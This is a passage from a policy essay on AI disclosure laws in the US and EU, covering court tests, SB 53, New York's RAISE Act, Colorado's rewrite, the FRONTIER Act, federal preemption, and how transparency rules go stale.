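None of the three tests clearly accommodates the claim that someone is simply owed information. In applying them, courts consider what interest the state has and how far the law advances it, whereas under the ethical justification a bank should give an applicant its reasons even if nothing changes as a result. A lawyer who made that argument to a judge might sound as if she were defending transparency for its own sake.

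Rules based on ethical duties may still survive in court, because states can defend them on other grounds. Telling customers that Emma, the bank's chat assistant, is a machine keeps them from being misled, much like the extra sentence in the Ohio lawyer's advertisement. The reasons for refusing a loan are facts about a transaction the applicant has just attempted, and she can use them to correct a mistake. American lenders have had to give such reasons since the 1970s. These disclosures are short and go to a particular person, so a company would struggle to show that they are unduly burdensome.

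Lazar's argument that citizens are entitled to know how powerful organisations govern them is harder to use in defending a disclosure law in court. It likens a credit-scoring company more to a government than to a seller. A state that relied on this argument could end up telling the court that the required explanation is about political power, which would help the company argue for strict scrutiny.

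### Proportionality in Europe

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression, the right to property and the freedom to conduct a business. A law can limit these rights if it pursues a legitimate aim by suitable and necessary means, and if the burden isn't out of proportion to the benefit. European courts can apply this test without first deciding whether a disclosure is commercial speech. In CK's dispute over her credit score, the Court of Justice required trade secrets to be weighed case by case alongside other interests.

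The reason for a law still matters in Europe, because judges must know what a burden is for to decide whether it is proportionate. But a disclosure isn't suspect there just because it contains a prediction or concerns a disputed subject. The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms assess the risks they create, including risks to children, and publish reports on the results. The Ninth Circuit blocked a similar requirement in *NetChoice*. The safety reports that frontier developers send to the EU's AI Office also depend on predictions, and a company challenging the reporting requirement would have to argue that it is excessive or unnecessary.

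This approach lets European lawmakers ask for information that California's legislature may not be able to get. It can also leave a company less certain about what it must reveal, since the answer may depend on how an official balances interests in its case. The American tests currently aren't much more predictable, because judges often disagree about which one to use.

### Writing a law that can survive

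Sokhansanj and Arnold advise American legislators to require companies to disclose facts rather than judgments, to tie those facts to a product and its users, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. They add that a court that strikes down a badly drafted law may set a precedent against better ones. The 2018 ruling on crisis pregnancy centres already affects how judges treat warnings about product risks.

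*Sanchez* and xAI's lawsuit suggest some further precautions:

- State the purpose of each disclosure in the law itself, naming who will use it and for what decision.
- Gather evidence for every stated purpose before the law passes, and leave out purposes that have none.
- Ask for information that the company already has, instead of making it investigate third parties.
- Let companies send genuine trade secrets to a regulator, and have someone outside the company check what they withhold from the public.
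- Apply the duty to future products, or give companies a chance to withdraw old ones.
- Make each item severable, so that a court can remove one without blocking the rest.

Giving many reasons for a law helps less in court than in a legislature. The state can defend the law on more grounds, but opponents can quote the most political reason against the whole law, as xAI tried to do with the Labor Federation's remark about bias. Legislators can reduce that risk by putting the training-data summary and any inquiry into bias in separate provisions with separate purposes.

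Legislators might also consider regulating what AI developers do instead of requiring disclosure. The judges in *Sanchez* wrote that California could regulate emissions directly instead of making companies discuss climate risk. By the same reasoning, a law that required developers to test models for dangerous capabilities and fix serious flaws would mainly regulate conduct, and might face fewer First Amendment objections than one that made them publish their views on catastrophe. Legislators often choose disclosure because it is easier to pass than a safety rule, but a requirement to disclose forecasts of catastrophic risk may be harder to defend in court.

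## Which reasons survive political change

Disclosure rules are often easier to pass than safety rules, and since 2024 they have also been easier to keep. When lawmakers in California, New York and Colorado cut back their AI laws, they dropped duties to prevent harm but kept most of the duties to report, notify and explain. Disclosure rules have done worse in the EU, where some will take effect late, and in Congress, where a bill on training data has not made it out of committee.

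### California and New York: safety

Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to take precautions as well as describe them. They would have had to keep the ability to shut a model down, withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and pay for outside audits. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting.

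These objections applied almost equally to SB 53, which he signed a year later. It has the same computing threshold as the earlier bill, 10^26 operations, and takes no more account of where people use a model. But it no longer required developers to build in a way to shut a model down, withhold any model from release or hire an auditor, only to write a safety plan, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

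The argument had also changed. SB 1047's supporters mainly wanted to prevent catastrophes, while SB 53's supporters could cite the California report and argue that the state needed better evidence. A legislator who doubts that AI is dangerous can still vote for a bill that gathers that evidence.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it.

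| | As passed in June 2025 | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Full duties apply to | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power for training | Developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Release of a model | Forbidden if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |

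Hochul's reason was that the two states would have a common benchmark while the federal government did nothing. Consistency doesn't change the size of the risk, and New York gave up the one rule that could have stopped a release. But consistency probably made both laws politically safer, since a developer that complies with one gains little from the other's repeal. Illinois adopted the same design within ten months of SB 53's signing.

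### Colorado and Brussels: duties to individuals

Governor Polis signed Colorado's AI Act in 2024, though he worried about the burden on technology companies and objected that it regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced the law in May. By then xAI and the Justice Department had sued, but no court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

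The replacement kept notices and explanations but dropped the duty to prevent discrimination, which was the part Polis had objected to.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed its "digital omnibus", a package of changes meant to simplify digital rules. It argued that the technical standards companies needed for the AI Act's high-risk rules weren't ready, and that simpler rules would help European businesses compete. The high-risk rules were then delayed to December 2027, so until then the right to an explanation under Article 86 applies to few decisions. The rules on chatbot notices took effect on time. A companion proposal on data protection would let organisations refuse access requests made for purposes other than protecting personal data. CK got her explanation through an access request, so a company might try to use such a rule against someone who mainly wants to dispute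 being turned down.

The reasons given in both places concerned cost and timing, not whether people are owed explanations. Even if supporters of an ethical duty establish that explanations are owed, people can go without them for years, because few notice when they don't receive one.

Who has to comply with these laws may explain their histories as well as the reasons behind them do, so safety isn't necessarily the more persuasive reason. SB 53's full duties apply to a small number of rich companies, and the major ones were already publishing safety frameworks. Colorado's original law and the EU's high-risk rules apply to banks, employers, schools and hospitals, which have much less experience with AI and many more allies in legislatures. The omnibus also left the EU's training-data summaries on schedule. These serve public welfare more than safety, but they too are required of relatively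 few companies.

### Congress: public welfare

Representative Don Beyer first introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act in 2023. The latest version, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094* (2026), covers models with more than 10 million monthly users. It would require their developers to disclose training-data sources, safety-test results and known risks, under rules the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would write within a year. A violation would count as a breach of the FTC Act, but the law firm Alston & Bird notes that the bill creates no new penalties. The House referred it to a committee on 26 March 2026, the last action LegisLetter lists.

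The bill's supporters give two reasons for it. According to a summary on Capitol Releases, the information would help protect consumers and would help artists and creators, who know very little about what developers train on. Much of the political push for the bill comes from creators because they have a large, specific interest in it, while each consumer has only a small one.

Other proposals serve creators more directly. Senator Peter Welch's TRAIN Act would let copyright owners subpoena a developer's training records to find out whether it used their work. This is close to the membership access that Shen and colleagues describe, and it would answer the novelist's question far better than a public summary. A draft bill from Senator Blackburn's office combines provisions on copyright and training data with preemption of state laws, so creators could get a federal rule on training data but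 might have to accept the loss of state ones.

### From an executive order to a federal bill

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, but a president can't make federal law alone. Congress has to pass a statute or give an agency the power to make rules that override state law. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that in 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill.

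President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, sought a similar result without a statute. It directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order also told officials to look for state laws that compel disclosure in violation of the First Amendment, and it asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would displace state ones. The administration was therefore treating disclosure as a burden to remove while considering whether to require it nationally.

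In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Lowenstein Sandler's *What the Framework Does–and Does Not Do* describes preemption as the plan's main mechanism. The plan would spare some laws of "general applicability" that protect children and consumers. A commentary in Lawfare warns that this phrase might cover only laws that happen to apply to AI, so laws written specifically for AI could still be preempted.

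The FTC then voted on 1 July to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. According to Broadband Breakfast, the FTC argues in the statement that federal regulation implicitly displaces state laws such as Colorado's original AI Act wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement wouldn't bind a court, but it might make other states more cautious about copying Colorado.

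#### The June draft

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It paired a federal requirement to disclose catastrophic risks with a three-year bar on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes disclosure duties much like SB 53's, along with audits by licensed outside organisations, stronger whistleblower protection and fines of up to $1 million a day.

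The draft treated the three kinds of law differently. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", according to a document from Trahan's office described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A federal version would replace them, and state attorneys general could help enforce it. California's AB 2013 would simply be preempted. The nearest federal substitute was a pilot template for documenting models, with items such as the training data's end date. The draft didn't preempt laws on the use of AI, so Colorado could have kept requiring lenders to explain their decisions.

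The Institute for Law & AI called the draft a true bipartisan compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, accepted real duties for developers, while Trahan, who had favoured stronger oversight, accepted broad preemption. The institute thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, objected that the draft would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling.

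#### The FRONTIER Act

The two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. This provision targets the laws in California, New York and Illinois. AB 2013 appears to fall outside it, because training-data summaries have little to do with catastrophic risk.

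The federal duties would be stronger than SB 53's in several ways:

- A government official would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company couldn't comply by promising almost nothing.
- Large developers would need an independent audit every year, and the very largest would need continuing assessment by a licensed organisation.
- Loss of control would be reportable even if nobody was hurt, which would probably cover an event like the Hugging Face break-in.
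- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days.

The bill also defines large developers partly by what they spend on AI. A company that had spent $1 billion over three years would need revenue of only $50 million over the same period to count as large. That would cover many well-funded start-ups that have lighter duties under SB 53.

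Obernolte defended the bill as a way to protect Americans from catastrophe and give developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). This combination explains much of the safety justification's success in Washington, because developers get preemption in return for the duties, which gives safety advocates a reason to consider it.

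On 19 November Trahan asked for better terms, proposing "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does. Suppose the federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, as the June draft did. New York could then keep its 72-hour deadline, which it would lose if the federal law were a ceiling. The comparison is harder when a state demands faster reports from fewer companies, because somebody would have to decide whether that law is more protective overall.

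#### The Senate bill and the next Congress

A bipartisan group of senators, Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford, announced an AI transparency bill on 24 September. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that the FTC would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. The four senators had signed a letter, published by the Office of Sen. Britt, that calls developers' reports on their models "the closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models". Nutrition labels have often been wrong, so the comparison is less reassuring than the senators intended. In the letter, the senators say such reports help outside evaluators assess risks and help consumers make informed decisions, so they rely on both safety and public welfare.

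| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365 | In force, but no court has ruled on the challenge to Colorado |
| FTC policy statement | Proposed |
| Great American AI Act | A discussion draft, followed by the narrower FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Referred to two House committees in July; Trahan wants to rewrite its preemption clause |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Referred to a House committee in March |
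| Senate disclosure bill | Announced in September, not law |

This Congress looks unlikely to pass any of the bills before it ends in January, and those it doesn't pass will die then. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). President Trump could still veto whatever they pass, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. A federal law therefore probably needs some preemption to satisfy the White House and enough state power to satisfy Democrats. That makes something like the FRONTIER Act more likely than a pure disclosure bill.

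### Who supports which reason

Developers tend to accept safety disclosure more readily than disclosure about their data. *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* reports that TechNet, an industry group, told Bloomberg Government its members support federal transparency rules that build trust and speed up innovation. National rules also spare developers from dealing with fifty legislatures. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and OpenAI later asked California to strengthen it. xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU's code, and sued over California's training-data law and Colorado's rules on automated decisions. Rivals can use a list of data sources to decide what to copy, and authors can use it to decide whom to sue, whereas a safety framework mostly shows rivals how careful a company is.

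Civil-liberties groups care more about people subject to AI decisions and about who has the power to protect them. EPIC criticised Colorado's rewrite for removing "many important safety and testing requirements", even though the rewrite kept the explanations. EPIC considers an explanation after a refusal a poor replacement for testing the model first. It has also opposed each of the administration's attempts to displace state laws.

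Creators often appeal to ethical duty. The AI Labeling Act of 2026 would require visible and machine-readable disclosures on AI-generated content, and its sponsors argue that "people deserve to know" in *Warner, Schatz, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Provide More Transparency* (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several songwriters' and composers' groups back the bill, according to *US senators revive bill that would force AI-generated audio, video and images* (Music Business Worldwide, 2026). Their members compete with generated songs and voices, so labels would also help them financially. This doesn't make the ethical argument wrong, but it gives the argument well-organised supporters, which the rejected loan applicant mostly lacks.

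Free-market analysts generally prefer disclosure to stricter rules, if there must be a law at all. Writing for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a veto could produce light-touch legislation that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, told Bloomberg Government that companies may welcome a federal standard but be wary of letting the FTC write it, because critics call the agency politicised. His concern is more about the regulator than the information. A company might accept a short list of disclosures in a statute but oppose a law that lets each new administration add to the list.

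Other groups think transparency is too weak on its own. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups wrote that it will "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards.

 

The signatories include Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute. They want the government to set mandatory safety standards, and they object that companies currently decide how much to reveal about incidents with unreleased models. ARI still sees a use for disclosure, and a month later it proposed making companies reveal how they use AI to develop new models, DiMolfetta reported.

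Some critics agree that safety is a good reason to regulate AI but think regulation should go beyond disclosure. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing for developers of advanced models in 2023, and in 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. In October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a plan for catastrophic risks on the same day that a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

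Polls show broad support for more than one of the reasons, but pollsters rarely ask people to choose between them. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. The same year, the Pew Research Center found that 76 percent thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether a person or AI had made a picture, video or text. The Gallup question combines safety with data security, and Pew's doesn't separate people who feel entitled to the truth from people who fear fraud. People who want to know whether AI made something also may not want a law requiring disclosure. The polls are better evidence that voters would tolerate disclosure rules than that they would punish a legislator for weakening them.

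### Laws that decay without repeal

A transparency law can remain in force while the information it produces becomes useless. Computing thresholds are especially likely to go out of date. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year. A dangerous ability that takes 10^26 operations in 2026 would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in 2029, which is less than a twentieth of SB 53's threshold and also below the EU's lower one. Cheaper chips would also let more companies exceed 10^26 operations with models that were no longer especially dangerous.

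The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) deals with only half of this problem. The official in charge would review the thresholds at least every two years, but could only raise them. Raising them would exempt companies whose models had become ordinary, but Congress would have to pass a new law to cover smaller models that had become dangerous. The European Commission can adjust its threshold in either direction and can also designate individual models that fall below it.

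Reports also become less informative over time, because once a company's lawyers have approved a statement, repeating it next year is cheaper and safer than writing a new one. Google's statement that its datasets may include copyrighted material could stay true for decades. A regulator could look for this problem by checking whether a report would be equally true of last year's model or a competitor's. Under the FRONTIER Act, the official would also review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year, which would at least give someone a regular chance to ask for more.

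Agencies also need staff to read the reports. Suppose 12 large developers each send a state agency four risk summaries a year and publish five reports on new models. If a specialist needs three days for each of these 108 documents, the agency needs about one and a half full-time specialists. They would cost little, but a legislature can easily leave them out of a budget, and the agency has to compete for staff with the companies it oversees. One contributor to the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser on the report has joined OpenAI. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the federal agency in charge, but Congress would have had to appropriate the money separately.

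The safety justification gives lawmakers the clearest reason to update a rule, because it links the information a law requires to a hazard. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, critics could judge SB 53's definition of an incident by the law's own purpose. The same reasoning can weaken a law if years pass without a catastrophe, because opponents can say the danger was exaggerated and supporters will struggle to show that the law prevented one.

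A disclosure rule justified by public welfare needs updating when readers stop learning anything from the disclosures. AB 2013 asks developers whether their training data includes copyrighted material, a question that became nearly useless once almost every large developer would answer yes. But no accident will show that a disclosure has stopped being useful, so somebody has to measure whether buyers and researchers still use it.

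Rules based on ethical duty need updating least. The duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot doesn't depend on computing power, and the loan applicant's claim to an explanation will be as strong in 2036 as it is now. But nothing forces legislators to revisit a rule that was weak from the start, such as one that exempts many of the businesses most likely to use AI. A fixed expiry date can force them to. The June draft had one, but it applied to the bar on state laws rather than to the disclosure duties. After three years, Congress would have had to decide whether the federal rules were still good enough to justify barring state laws.
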